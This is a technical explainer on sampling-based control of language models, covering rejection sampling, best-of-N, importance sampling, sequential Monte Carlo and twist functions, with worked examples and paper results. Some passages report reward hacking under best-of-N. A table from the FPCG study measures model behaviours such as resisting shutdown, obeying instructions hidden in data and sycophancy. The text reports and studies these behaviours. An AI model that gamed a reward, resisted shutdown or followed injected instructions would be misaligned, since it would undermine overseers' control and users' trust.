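1. Draw a text x from the base model.
2. Accept it with probability φ(x)/M, which for a pass-fail scorer means accepting every pass.
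3. If it fails, discard it and start again.

This procedure samples exactly from σ, because each round produces and accepts x with probability p0(x)φ(x)/M, which is proportional to σ(x). That holds only if the drafts come from p0. A user who draws from a steered model and accepts every draft that passes gets a sample of that model's passing texts, which isn't σ. A prompt that asks for the behaviour raises the pass rate, but it also changes p0 and therefore the target.

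If the pass rate is Z, the average number of draws is 1/Z, or 50 for a 2% pass rate. But 50 draws contain at least one pass only 64% of the time (1 − 0.98^50). For a 95% chance, the user needs 0.98^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ log 0.05 / log 0.98 = 148.3, or 149 draws. If each text has 200 tokens, the model generates an average of 10,000 tokens for each accepted text. Running the draws in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the computation.

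Graded scorers can require many more draws. If r ranges from 0 to 1 and λ = 0.1, a text with r = 0.5 passes with probability exp(−5), or 0.7%.

For some tests, the user can avoid repeating failures. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) considers rules that a program can check on an unfinished text, such as a grammar for computer code. Often fewer than 1% of drafts pass such rules. The paper's method, CARS, records every forbidden continuation it finds in a draft and subtracts its probability from later draws. If the model writes "0++" where the grammar allows only sums of digits, CARS rules out that opening and any text that starts with "+". The accepted texts still follow σ exactly. In some tests that generated inputs for finding software bugs, ruling out only the observed failures left the rejection rate above 99% after 1,000 samples, while CARS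 lowered it to 70–95% after 100. A test for cheerfulness rarely allows this, because almost any opening can still lead to a cheerful text.

### Best-of-N

Best-of-N draws N texts from the base model and returns the one with the highest score. This fixes the amount of computation in advance, but the output does not exactly follow the target distribution σ. With a pass-fail scorer and random tie-breaking, the method returns a correct sample from σ if any of the N texts passes, and a failing text otherwise. At a 2% pass rate and N = 50, it returns a failing text 36% of the time.

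With a graded scorer, only the ranking matters. If F(x) is the share of the base model's texts that score below x, and ties are negligible, best-of-N returns x with probability

p0(x) · N · F(x)^(N−1)

For N = 10, the top-scoring texts become ten times as probable as under the base model, while a text with the median score loses 98% of its probability. No text becomes more than N times as probable, so a small N preserves fluency well.

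Raising N makes a scoring error more likely to decide which draft is returned. Suppose one in 1,000 drafts is bad but gets the highest score. Best-of-N then returns a bad text 1% of the time at N = 10, 9.5% at N = 100 and 63% at N = 1,000. Researchers call it reward hacking when the score keeps rising while true quality falls. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved that with an imperfect reward model, best-of-N can get worse once N passes a threshold. They also found that accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose with N and then fell. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the same pattern on GSM8K, but finds that accuracy keeps improving with N when the method lowers the scores of answers unlike those the reward model was trained on.

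Researchers disagree about whether best-of-N needs replacing. Huang and colleagues proposed a form of rejection sampling that penalises large departures from the base model, and proved that its performance doesn't degrade as N grows. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, object that Huang and colleagues measured success by average true reward, which users often can't observe. If success instead means winning pairwise comparisons against the base model's answers, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is already optimal. They add that tuned best-of-N mostly did better in practice than the more complicated method. Both sides agree that a large N makes reward hacking more likely, so the user has to choose N with a quality measure other than the scorer. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the best setting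 the hacking threshold, beyond which further selection distorts the output without improving true reward.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling also draws N texts, but it can draw them from any proposal q that is able to produce every text in the target. Each draft gets the importance weight

w(x) = p0(x) · φ(x) / q(x)

and the method returns one draft with probability proportional to its weight. A draft that is twice as probable under q as under p0 gets half the weight it would otherwise have. If q is the base model, the weight is simply the score. For four drafts with scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.8, best-of-N always returns the last, whereas importance sampling returns it 57% of the time and the first 7% of the time.

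The output's distribution approaches σ as N grows, but only approximates it for any fixed N. With N = 1, the method returns its only draft regardless of the score. With a 2% pass rate and ten drafts from the base model, there is an 82% chance that every weight is zero. A proposal q that produces more passes helps, but if q is far from the target, one or two drafts end up with nearly all the weight.

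With q = p0 and φ = exp(r/λ), importance sampling is soft best-of-N, which spreads the choice over several high-scoring drafts so that one overestimated score can't decide it. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests this on models that control robots. With 75 candidates, good settings raised the share of tasks completed safely by 8–9 percentage points from 43.8%, but very soft selection lost most of that gain. No setting was best on every measure, so softening gives only modest protection against a scorer with systematic errors.

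### Rejection by token and by block

Whole-text rejection is wasteful because a failure late in the text means discarding everything before it. The number of draws grows in proportion to the coverage ratio, which is the largest value of σ(x)/p0(x) over whole texts x. The token-level coverage ratio is the largest value of the same ratio for a single next token, given the text so far.

Rohatgi and colleagues point out that for a text of H tokens, the text-level ratio can be 2^H or more even when the token-level ratio is only 2. Suppose the base model generates each token by tossing a fair coin, and a text passes only if every token is heads. Whole-text rejection needs 2^H drafts on average, or about a million for H = 20. Testing each token and redrawing it until it is heads takes two draws per token on average, or 40 in all.

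Token-level rejection is exact if the test uses the right quantity. Let V be the average score of all the base model's completions of a partial text. The target's next-token distribution is then

σ(next token | text so far) ∝ p0(next token | text so far) · V(text so far + next token)

In the coin example, V is zero after any tails and the same after heads at a given position, so a simple test is enough. In most tasks nobody knows V, and errors in estimating it can build up over a long text.

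A common substitute is to check only whether each token breaks a rule immediately, which can distort the result. Suppose a text can start with A or B with equal probability, and that 1% of continuations pass after A and 99% after B. Under the target, 1% of texts start with A. The token check accepts both openings because either can still lead to a pass, so half the texts start with A and then need an unlikely continuation to pass. Lipkin and colleagues give the example of a rule against words longer than five letters. A model can write "The Fed says the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg" without breaking this rule and then have no good way to continue.

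Block-level rejection tests a longer stretch of text, such as a sentence, before continuing. If each sentence in a ten-sentence text passes independently with probability 67.6%, and all ten must pass, the whole text passes 2% of the time. Rejecting whole texts therefore takes 500 generated sentences on average, while redrawing each failed sentence takes about 15. Redrawing sentences is exact here only because the choice of passing sentence doesn't affect whether later ones pass. When it does, block-level rejection distorts the target as token-level rejection does, although a scorer has more to judge in a sentence than in a token.

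### Adaptive weighted rejection sampling

Lipkin and colleagues' method, AWRS, speeds up token-level rejection and measures the distortion that it causes. Let z be the total probability of the tokens that would pass the test at the current position. Simple rejection takes 1/z draws on average. AWRS instead works as follows:

1. Draw a token and test it. If it fails, remove it, rescale the remaining probabilities and draw again.
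2. Keep the first token that passes.
3. With the failed tokens still removed, continue until a token passes again. This extra round only helps to estimate z.
4. Estimate z as (1 − ψ)/(n + 1), where ψ is the total probability of the tokens that failed before the first pass and n is the number of failures in both rounds.

Suppose only two tokens are possible, a bad one with probability 0.6 and a good one with probability 0.4. The estimate is 1 with probability 0.16 (no failures), 0.5 with probability 0.24 (a failure in the extra round) and 0.2 with probability 0.6 (a failure at the start). The average is 0.4, the true value of z. Lipkin and colleagues proved that the estimate's average always equals z.

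Multiplying the estimates along a text gives its importance weight. In the earlier example, texts that start with A have a position where z is 0.01, and texts that start with B have one where z is 0.99, so weighting restores the correct proportions. AWRS can also use these weights to resample unfinished texts.

Lipkin and colleagues compared several methods on tasks with strict rules, using Llama 3.1 8B models. Each cell shows accuracy and seconds per example.

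| Task | No control | Token rejection, unweighted | Ten whole texts, failures discarded | AWRS with resampling, five particles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries | 0.53 (0.8 s) | 0.57 (1.1 s) | 0.60 (2.8 s) | 0.61 (5.3 s) |
| JSON documents | 0.68 (2.4 s) | 0.78 (3.8 s) | 0.85 (6.2 s) | 0.90 (10.5 s) |
| Inferring a goal | 0.03 (1.1 s) | 0.18 (0.8 s) | 0.21 (4.6 s) | 0.53 (2.6 s) |
| Molecules | 0.15 (0.5 s) | 0.57 (0.6 s) | 0.54 (2.0 s) | 0.57 (1.5 s) |
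| Text patterns | 0.57 (0.1 s) | 0.99 (0.1 s) | 0.78 (0.3 s) | 0.99 (0.4 s) |

For molecules and text patterns, the token test accepts a token only if a valid completion exists, and unweighted token rejection did as well as the weighted method. In the other three tasks, the test can accept a token that has no valid completion, and weighting with resampling helped, most of all in goal inference. On text patterns, testing every token in the vocabulary took 6.9 seconds per example, about 50 times as long as adaptive rejection. All five tasks have rules that a program can check, so the results are weaker evidence about a behaviour such as politeness, which no single token violates.

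### Selection compared with activation steering

*Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) compares selection and steering directly. Its method, FPCG (Future Probe Controlled Generation), applies best-of-N sampling to each sentence. The unsteered model writes ten candidates for the next sentence, and a small classifier uses the model's activations after each one to predict how likely the finished answer is to show the target behaviour. FPCG keeps the candidate with the highest predicted likelihood, or the lowest when the user wants less of the behaviour.

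The table shows how often the behaviour appeared, in percent, when FPCG selected against it, without selection, and when FPCG selected for it.

| Behaviour | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Preferring immediate rewards | 5.1 / 46.2 / 88.9 | 10.3 / 24.0 / 60.2 |
| Seeking wealth | 15.1 / 43.1 / 81.2 | 6.3 / 7.7 / 25.3 |
| Resisting shutdown | 22.6 / 47.0 / 78.1 | 34.7 / 51.8 / 63.3 |
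| Complying with harmful requests | 29.0 / 70.2 / 89.5 | 3.3 / 15.7 / 43.3 |
| Obeying instructions hidden in data | 28.2 / 61.6 / 82.1 | 58.0 / 85.3 / 94.0 |
| Siding with users who are in the wrong | 13.8 / 69.7 / 93.9 | 43.2 / 58.5 / 86.7 |

For comparison, Kortukov and colleagues steered the same models with difference-of-means vectors. On the DeepSeek model, they used the strongest setting that left fewer than 10% of answers in an unusable format. They tested six behaviours, each in two directions. Steering raised perplexity in 9 of these 12 settings, while FPCG raised it in one. FPCG had a stronger effect than steering on three behaviours, about the same effect on one, and a slightly weaker effect on compliance with harmful requests and siding with users. In a second comparison, with steering at a different layer, FPCG had the stronger effect on all six.

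Steering did better on some other models. On gpt-oss-20b, it had a stronger effect than FPCG on three behaviours but broke nearly all the answers on the other three. On QwQ-32B, its effect was usually stronger, but it failed on resisting shutdown, where FPCG worked. FPCG also left some answers unusable, including 18% of gpt-oss-20b's when it selected for wealth seeking and 15% of the DeepSeek model's when it selected for siding with users.

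FPCG can only choose among sentences that the model already writes, which probably explains its uneven results. The DeepSeek model gave mixed answers to most prompts when asked repeatedly, and selection changed its behaviour considerably. FPCG differs from the steering vectors both in selecting sentences and in using a prediction of future behaviour, whereas the vectors came from finished answers. Some of its advantage may therefore come from the better signal rather than from selection. Drawing ten candidates per sentence generates about ten times as much text, although choosing between two already had a clear effect.

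In *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models*, Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues (2025) compared best-of-N with RE-Control, which adjusts the model's last-layer activations at each token to raise a learned estimate of future reward. They tested Llama 3 8B on a set of human-preference prompts and scored the answers with the reward model UltraRM, where higher is better. Best-of-N averaged −2.38 and RE-Control −9.28, but best-of-N had 1,024 attempts per prompt, and UltraRM both picked and rated the answers. When another reward model guided both methods and UltraRM only rated the results, the gap narrowed to −6.42 against −9.62.

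Kanai and colleagues' method, AISP, uses importance sampling to find what to add to the activations. In each of 32 rounds, it generates 32 answers with random noise added to the last-layer activations, weights them mainly by reward, and moves the centre of the noise towards the weighted average. With 1,024 answers each, AISP had an average UltraRM reward of −1.39, compared with −2.38 for best-of-N. GPT-4 preferred AISP's answers in 51.3% of comparisons and best-of-N's in 42.0%. On a second dataset, AISP again got the higher reward, but GPT-4 preferred each method's answers equally often.

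## Particle filtering: resampling while the text is being written

Importance sampling computes weights only after every draft is finished, so a draft that goes wrong in its first sentence takes as much computation as a good one. Particle filtering, also called sequential Monte Carlo (SMC), applies the same kind of weights to unfinished texts. It writes several texts in parallel, and from time to time it drops those with low weights and copies those with high weights. The copies soon differ because the model draws new tokens for each one separately.

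Particle filters date from the early 1990s, when researchers used them to track a changing system from a stream of measurements, as Naesseth, Lindsten and Schön (2019) recount in *Elements of Sequential Monte Carlo*. Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) applied the method to large language models in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*.

### The algorithm

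The scorer φ rates only finished texts, so the user also needs a partial score ψ for unfinished ones. It equals 1 for the empty text and φ for a finished text, and it may be zero only if no completion could score above zero. With N particles, the method works as follows:

1. Start N empty texts, each with weight 1.
2. Extend each unfinished text by one token drawn from the proposal q.
3. Multiply each text's weight by p0(token | text so far) / q(token | text so far), and by ψ(new text) / ψ(old text).
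4. Compute the effective sample size, ESS = (Σw)² / Σw².
5. If the ESS is below a threshold such as N/2, resample: draw N texts from the current ones with probabilities proportional to their weights, and give each the average weight.
6. Return to step 2 until every text is finished, then choose one as the output. Texts that finish early keep their place and can still be copied or dropped.

The ESS measures how evenly the weight is spread. It equals N when all the weights are the same and 1 when one text has all the weight. If q is the base model, the ratio of probabilities in step 3 is always 1, so only the partial scores affect the weights.

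The partial scores cancel when their ratios are multiplied over the course of a text. Suppose the partial score goes from 1 to 1.4 to 0.9 and the final score is 0.8. The product of the three score factors, 1.4/1, 0.9/1.4 and 0.8/0.9, is 0.8. Without resampling, the final weight is therefore the ordinary importance weight p0(x)φ(x)/q(x), whatever partial scores the user chose. A poor ψ makes the method copy the wrong texts, so it needs more particles, but the output's distribution still approaches σ as N grows. The ideal ψ is proportional to the average score of a text's completions, which twist functions try to estimate.

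### An example with four particles

Suppose a user wants a cheerful hotel review and has four texts in progress, with invented weights that add up to 2.

| Text so far | Weight | Normalised weight | Expected copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The room was damp | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| The room was small | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.4 |
| The room was fine | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.6 |
| The room was lovely | 1.4 | 0.70 | 2.8 |

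The ESS is 1 / (0.05² + 0.10² + 0.15² + 0.70²) = 1/0.525, or about 1.9, so the four texts are equivalent to about two equally weighted ones. A threshold of N/2 = 2 triggers resampling, while a threshold of N/3 would let the texts continue. The expected number of copies of each text is N times its normalised weight, and the most likely population after resampling is three copies of "The room was lovely" and one of another text. Each text then has weight 0.5, which keeps the total at 2.

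### Resampling schemes

The simplest scheme makes N independent draws, like spinning a roulette wheel N times, with each text's slot as wide as its weight. Each text gets the right number of copies on average, but the actual number varies a lot. In the example, "lovely" takes all four places 24% of the time and disappears 0.8% of the time. Systematic resampling spins the wheel once and reads it at N evenly spaced points, so "lovely" always gets two or three copies and at least one other text always survives.

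Both schemes reset all the weights to the same value. *Chopthin-Consensus Power Sampling* (Ahmadi, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) applies an older statistical method, chopthin, to language models. Chopthin lets the weights stay unequal but limits the ratio between the largest and the smallest, to about 5.8 in the paper's setting. It splits only very heavy texts, leaves medium-weight ones alone, and keeps light ones with a probability that depends on their weight. Light texts that survive get a larger weight to make up for the risk of deletion. The table shows how often each text in the example survives.

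| Text | Independent draws | Systematic | Chopthin |
|---|---|---|---|
| damp | 19% | 20% | 38% |
| small | 34% | 40% | 77% |
| fine | 48% | 60% | 100% |
| lovely | 99% | 100% | 100% |

Lew and colleagues avoid duplicates in another way. They extend each text K times, which gives up to K × N candidates, and then select N of them without replacement, adjusting the weights to keep the method unbiased.

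The choice of scheme seems to matter less than these differences suggest. Ahmadi and colleagues compared Chopthin with systematic resampling on three models and five sets of maths, science and coding problems, using 32 particles. The target was the base model's distribution raised to a power, which favours texts to which the model already assigns high probability. With Chopthin, the final population contained a correct answer more often in 13 of the 15 settings. But when both methods chose their answers by the same majority vote, Chopthin was more accurate in nine settings, equal in two and less accurate in four. Wang, Yu and colleagues used a similar target in *Cache Coherent Resampling for Efficient Test Time Scaling in LLM Reasoning* and also found that results depended little on the scheme. Systematic resampling is a sensible default because it removes much of the randomness from resampling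 without extra computation.

### How many particles, and how often to resample

Each particle takes about as much computation as generating one ordinary text, although running them in parallel shortens the wait. Most of the experiments below use between 5 and 50 particles. In theory, the number a task needs depends on the quality of the partial scores and the proposal.

Resampling after every token is risky because a few words can mislead the scorer. "The room was not" may look gloomy just before it becomes "The room was not bad at all". Waiting longer avoids such mistakes, but the model uses more computation on texts that have already failed. A sentence is the natural unit for tone. Loula and colleagues advance Python programs one line at a time. *Sampling for Quality* (Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses blocks of 64 tokens for code and 512 for maths and science, where the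 scorer needs a longer stretch of reasoning.

The threshold adds a second control by preventing resampling when the weights are nearly equal. Resampling then would be wasteful because it deletes some texts at random. Loula and colleagues give N/3 as an example threshold, and GenLM Control, a software library for these methods, uses N/2 by default.

### Choosing the output

As in importance sampling, the user can draw one finished text with probability proportional to its weight. Taking the text with the highest weight is more common when the user wants a single good answer, but, like best-of-N, it favours texts that the scorer has overrated. The user can also rank the finished texts with a separate scorer.

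If the texts contain answers that can be compared, the user can take a vote. Ahmadi and colleagues first merge identical texts, because copies made by resampling aren't independent votes, and then return the answer that appears in the most texts. This did at least as well as a weighted draw in 28 of 30 comparisons. Voting doesn't work for a task like writing a hotel review, where every text is a different valid answer.

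### Evidence from rules that a program can check

Lew and colleagues presented demonstrations but no benchmark. In one, LLaMA-7B continued "The Fed says" under the rule against words longer than five letters. Beam search keeps the most probable partial texts at each step, and when it kept many of them, its whole continuation was the word "no". That continuation had a probability of about 8 in a million, but each longer text was even less probable. SMC, which samples instead of searching for the most probable text, produced full sentences about the Fed buying debt.

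In another demonstration, the text had to be probable under two prompts at once. Drawing tokens from the two prompts' combined distribution approximated the target better than drawing from one prompt and using the other only to compute weights. Weighting therefore cannot replace a good proposal, which is also why particles are drawn from a steered model.

Loula and colleagues tested the method's parts separately. Their proposal rules out tokens that break a grammar, and slower checks, such as running an unfinished program on a test case, change the particles' weights. The table shows results with ten particles. They measured accuracy on three tasks and, on the molecule task, scored how drug-like the molecules were from 0 to 1. The data science task had no grammar rule.

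| Method | Inferring a goal | Molecules | Data science | Database queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.53 |
| Grammar only | 0.09 | 0.19 | – | 0.56 |
| Grammar, checks and weights, no resampling | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| The same with resampling | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.62 |

The slow checks brought large gains in every task except database queries. Correcting the weights for the grammar's distortion brought small gains or none. Resampling helped in three tasks and made no difference to database queries. It also saved computation, since in three of the four tasks SMC did at least as well as importance sampling that used ten times as many particles. The slow checks rarely added more than about 30 milliseconds per token.

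These tasks suit particle filtering because a program can often detect early that a partial text has failed, such as when a query uses a wrong column name. Resampling should help less with tone. A cheerful review can include a gloomy sentence, so a scorer has less evidence for judging a half-written one.

### Evidence from learned scorers

For open-ended work, the partial score usually comes from another model. In *Rollout Roulette*, Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues (2025) used a process reward model, which rates a solution after each step of reasoning. They resampled after each rating and used a reward model to choose the final answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. Every method except the single answer had a budget of 32 generated solutions.

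| Model | Single answer | Best-of-N | Beam search | Particle filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 54.4 | 67.8 | 76.2 | 79.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 70.0 | 81.8 | 83.0 | 84.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 79.6 | 82.6 | 86.9 | 87.7 |

Most of the improvement over best-of-N comes from using the scores during generation, which beam search also does. Resampling at random, instead of always keeping the top scorers as beam search does, added 0.8 to 3.1 points. Puri and colleagues argue that randomness protects solutions whose first steps score too low, and they report that particle filtering needs 4 to 16 times fewer solutions than the next best method to reach the same accuracy. This count excludes the scorer's computation, although the scorer has 7 billion parameters and two of the models it guides have only 1.5 billion.

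Markovic-Voronov and colleagues made two changes to a plain particle filter. After resampling, their method proposes a new final block for each duplicate with a low reward. It then writes two short continuations of the old and new versions and compares how promising they look to decide whether to accept the new block. With Qwen2.5 7B and 16 particles, the plain filter solved 78.7% of HumanEval coding problems and 71.0% of MATH500. The modified filter solved 87.8% and 79.0%.

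They also varied the number of particles from 2 to 128 on 82 of the coding problems. Best-of-N and plain SMC both stopped improving at 16 particles, with about 73% of the problems solved, while the repaired version reached 94% at roughly 144,000 tokens per problem. Plain SMC's plateau is more informative because both SMC versions ran unit tests as they wrote, whereas best-of-N ranked its drafts only by the base model's probability. Extra particles seem to help little once the partial scores keep steering them down the same paths.

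### Evidence from grammar control

Among these studies, *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (McCurdy, Vigly and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to controlling style. Small models write replies for learners of English that must contain a given construction, such as "enjoy" followed by a verb ending in "-ing". The partial score is a text search that takes little compute and reduces a penalty once a cue such as "enjoy" appears. When the reply is finished, a parser checks for the full construction. The particles come from the unsteered model, and the one with the highest weight becomes the reply.

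In the first experiment, Qwen 2 0.5B used the construction in 58% of its replies when given only a detailed prompt. Eight particles raised this to 98%, above the 96% reported in earlier work for Llama 3.3 70B, a model 140 times as large. With four particles, limiting the model to about 3,400 word forms that beginners know cut success from 95% to 85%, and using eight particles raised it to 94%. At 32 particles, the three smaller models still generated over 100 words per minute, but Llama 3.1 8B generated 60, slower than the 70 to 90 that learners read.

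In the second experiment, Llama 3.1 8B continued natural dialogues and had to use between one and six constructions in a single reply. Language models judged the constructions and rated quality on a scale up to 5.

| Particles | Constructions present (%) | Present when six required (%) | Appropriateness | Relevance | Grammatical correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.2 | 38.2 | 4.12 | 4.20 | 4.56 |
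| 4 | 67.5 | 60.3 | 3.96 | 4.03 | 4.45 |
| 8 | 71.6 | 66.7 | 3.94 | 4.04 | 4.46 |
| 32 | 78.1 | 68.2 | 3.94 | 4.02 | 4.50 |

Success rose by 29 points while each quality score fell by less than 0.2. Nearly all of that drop had occurred by four particles, and going from 4 to 32 added 11 points of success. With activation steering, however, raising the strength α keeps lowering coherence. This is because adding particles brings the output closer to a fixed target that still contains the base model's probabilities, while raising α changes the target.

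For comparison, an earlier system that adjusted token probabilities with trained classifiers reached 69.1%. Combining that system with fine-tuning gave 68.5% and lowered grammatical correctness from 2.90 to 2.02. These quality scores can't be compared directly with those in the table because the unsteered model's scores differed between the two set-ups. McCurdy and colleagues also asked people to rate a sample of replies. The human ratings were somewhat lower than the models', but they also showed the constructions appearing more often with more particles.

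A third experiment tested over 1,200 constructions, using checks written by GPT-5.4. With 16 particles, Llama 3.1 8B produced over 70% of them at every difficulty level. The constructions are all local, and a parser can find them. Sustaining a tone through a whole text is harder, and nobody has shown the same flat quality curve for that.

### When every text has the same ancestor

Resampling removes some openings each time it runs and never creates new ones, so the surviving texts may all descend from one early text. If the user resampled ten equally weighted texts by independent draws after every token, all ten would share a single ancestor after roughly 18 tokens on average. Uneven weights make this happen faster. The final texts may then differ only in their last sentences, and if the shared opening is bad, further resampling cannot replace it.

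The effective sample size (ESS) doesn't detect this problem, because ten copies of one text have equal weights, which gives the maximum ESS of 10. Ahmadi and colleagues therefore also count how many original texts still have descendants and how many distinct texts remain at the end. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math 7B, systematic resampling ended with an average of 13.0 distinct texts out of 32, and Chopthin with 15.2.

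*Beyond the Frontier* (2026) keeps old partial texts in the pool, so a later resampling can return to one that is no longer in the current population.

### Overconfident early scores

Shared ancestry does most harm when the ancestor is selected too early. Giannone, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling*, took unfinished 1,000-token solutions to 128 maths problems. They compared the process reward model's scores with how often the language model reached a correct answer when it completed each solution many times. The scores were consistently too high. They also differed widely between solutions, although the evidence at that stage rarely justifies large differences, and resampling deleted solutions that could have succeeded.

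Their remedy, Entropic Particle Filtering, flattens the resampling probabilities when the ESS falls to N/2 or below. It does this by raising each weight to a power below 1, which starts near ESS/N and moves towards 1 as the text grows. The flattening stops halfway through the text. In the hotel example, the starting power would be 1.9/4, or 0.48, which lowers the share of "lovely" from 70% to 46% and raises the share of "damp" from 5% to 13%. An optional addition writes one more step for each text and includes that step's score before resampling. Flattening helps the search, but it changes the distribution of the output unless the user carries the difference forward in the weights.

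On problems from AIME, a hard maths competition, the results averaged over budgets of 2 to 32 particles were:

| Model and year | Plain particle filter | Entropic version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, 2024 | 9.0% | 11.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, 2024 | 21.6% | 21.0% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, 2025 | 4.5% | 7.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, 2025 | 19.8% | 25.1% |

Each year's competition has only 30 problems, so a difference of three points is about one problem, although the averages cover five runs at each budget. Giannone and colleagues write that the method helps most with few particles, but in their own results it appears to help more with many. For the 1.5B model on the 2024 problems, the entropic version led 17.1% to 11.2% when the average favoured large budgets, but trailed 5.6% to 7.0% when it favoured small ones. With two or four particles, there is little diversity to protect. They acknowledge that flattening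 also can't correct a scorer that is consistently wrong.

### Using the effective sample size as a warning

A user can record the ESS at every step without knowing whether the output is good. Wang and colleagues found that its lowest value during a run, divided by N, strongly predicted failure. Giannone and colleagues likewise found that accuracy rose with ESS/N. A very low ESS means that nearly all the particles after the next resampling will be copies of one or two texts. Hard problems may cause both the low ESS and the wrong answer, so forcing the ESS up won't necessarily help, but a low minimum takes little computation to detect and is still a reason to run the prompt again with more particles.

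The Adaptive SMC method adjusts the number of particles to the difficulty of the problem and reduces the computation needed to copy them. A language model stores intermediate results, called keys and values, for every token it has read, so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again for each new token. Adaptive SMC rearranges these results along with the texts, so each copied particle can reuse its ancestor's results instead of recomputing them. Lew and colleagues had avoided the same recomputation by storing results in a tree, where texts with the same opening share one branch.

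On MATH500, with a budget equivalent to 128 samples, Adaptive SMC answered 80.6% of problems correctly, and 95% of runs finished within 73.7 seconds. A method that repeatedly revises one text needed up to 1,318 seconds to finish the same share of runs, mainly because it can't process its attempts in parallel.

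## Twist functions: scoring unfinished text

Particle filtering needs a partial score for every unfinished text, and a simple rule can't provide one for a behaviour such as cheerfulness. Both cheerful and gloomy reviews can begin with "The room was". A classifier built for finished reviews doesn't help much here, because it rates the tone so far, while resampling depends on how the text is likely to end. For example, "I was dreading this hotel" sounds gloomy, but it may lead to praise more often than "The lobby is nice" does.

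Some scorers are also unreliable on text that stops in an awkward place. Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Reject, Resample, Repeat* that a reward model for maths often gave unreliable scores when a solution broke off mid-sentence or mid-expression. They therefore cut each block back to its last full stop, line break or similar mark before scoring it.

A twist function ψ reads an unfinished text and predicts the score that its completions will get.

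### The optimal twist

Let x_{1:t} be the first t tokens of a text and T its full length. The optimal twist is the same quantity as V in token-level rejection, the average final score when the base model writes the rest:

ψ*(x_{1:t}) = Σ p0(x_{t+1:T} | x_{1:t}) · φ(x_{1:T})

The sum runs over all possible completions. With a pass-fail scorer, ψ* is the probability that the finished text will pass. It equals Z for the empty text and φ for a finished text.

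Multiplying both sides by p0(x_{1:t}) shows why this is the right quantity:

p0(x_{1:t}) · ψ*(x_{1:t}) = Σ p0(x_{1:T}) · φ(x_{1:T}) = Z · σ(x_{1:t})

Here σ(x_{1:t}) is the share of texts in the target distribution that begin with x_{1:t}. Partial texts that follow p0 · ψ* therefore have the same distribution as finished target texts cut off at token t.

The optimal twist also obeys a recursion, in which the value of a text is the average of its values one token later:

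ψ*(x_{1:t}) = Σ p0(x_{t+1} | x_{1:t}) · ψ*(x_{1:t+1})

The number of completions grows exponentially with length, so users have to work with an estimate. Most of the research is about how to get a good estimate and how much its errors matter.

### From twists to weights and proposals

At step t, the particle filter aims for partial texts in proportion to p0(x_{1:t}) · ψ(x_{1:t}). Suppose its particles matched the corresponding aim at step t − 1, and each then drew a token from the proposal q. They now follow p0(x_{1:t−1}) · ψ(x_{1:t−1}) · q(x_t | x_{1:t−1}). Dividing the first expression by the second gives the importance weight:

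w_t = [p0(x_t | x_{1:t−1}) / q(x_t | x_{1:t−1})] · [ψ(x_{1:t}) / ψ(x_{1:t−1})]

This is the update from the particle filter's third step.

The twist can also help to choose the tokens. The twist-induced proposal multiplies the base model's probability for each possible next token by the twist of the text that the token would produce:

q(x_t | x_{1:t−1}) = p0(x_t | x_{1:t−1}) · ψ(x_{1:t}) / S(x_{1:t−1})

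where S(x_{1:t−1}) is the sum of the numerator over the whole vocabulary. Putting this q into the weight formula leaves

w_t = S(x_{1:t−1}) / ψ(x_{1:t−1})

The new token cancels out, so the weight is the same whichever token is drawn. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) proved in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* that no other proposal gives the one-step weights a lower variance.

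S requires a twist value for every token in the vocabulary. The twist networks of Zhao and colleagues output all these values at once, just as a language model outputs all its next-token probabilities. A reward model that scores one text at a time would need a separate pass for each candidate token. The true scorer φ would also need these separate passes at the last token, so Zhao and colleagues draw that token using a learned approximation of φ and then correct the weight.

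### A two-word example

Suppose a hotel review has only two words. The base model starts with "Tiny" 70% of the time and "Bright" 30%. The second word is "charming" 25% of the time after "Tiny" and 75% of the time after "Bright", and otherwise it is "dull". The scorer gives 0.9 to reviews ending in "charming" and 0.1 to those ending in "dull".

| Text | Base probability | Score | Product | Target probability |
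|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny, charming | 0.175 | 0.9 | 0.1575 | 37.5% |
| Tiny, dull | 0.525 | 0.1 | 0.0525 | 12.5% |
| Bright, charming | 0.225 | 0.9 | 0.2025 | 48.2% |
| Bright, dull | 0.075 | 0.1 | 0.0075 | 1.8% |

The products add up to Z = 0.42. The optimal twist of "Tiny" is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3, and that of "Bright" is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7.

The twist-induced proposal picks each first word half the time, because 0.7 × 0.3 and 0.3 × 0.7 both equal 0.21. After "Tiny", the products are 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225 and 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.075, so it picks "charming" 75% of the time. The two words together therefore have a probability of 0.5 × 0.75 = 37.5%, which is the target probability in the table. The other three rows match in the same way, so a single particle produces an exact sample without resampling.

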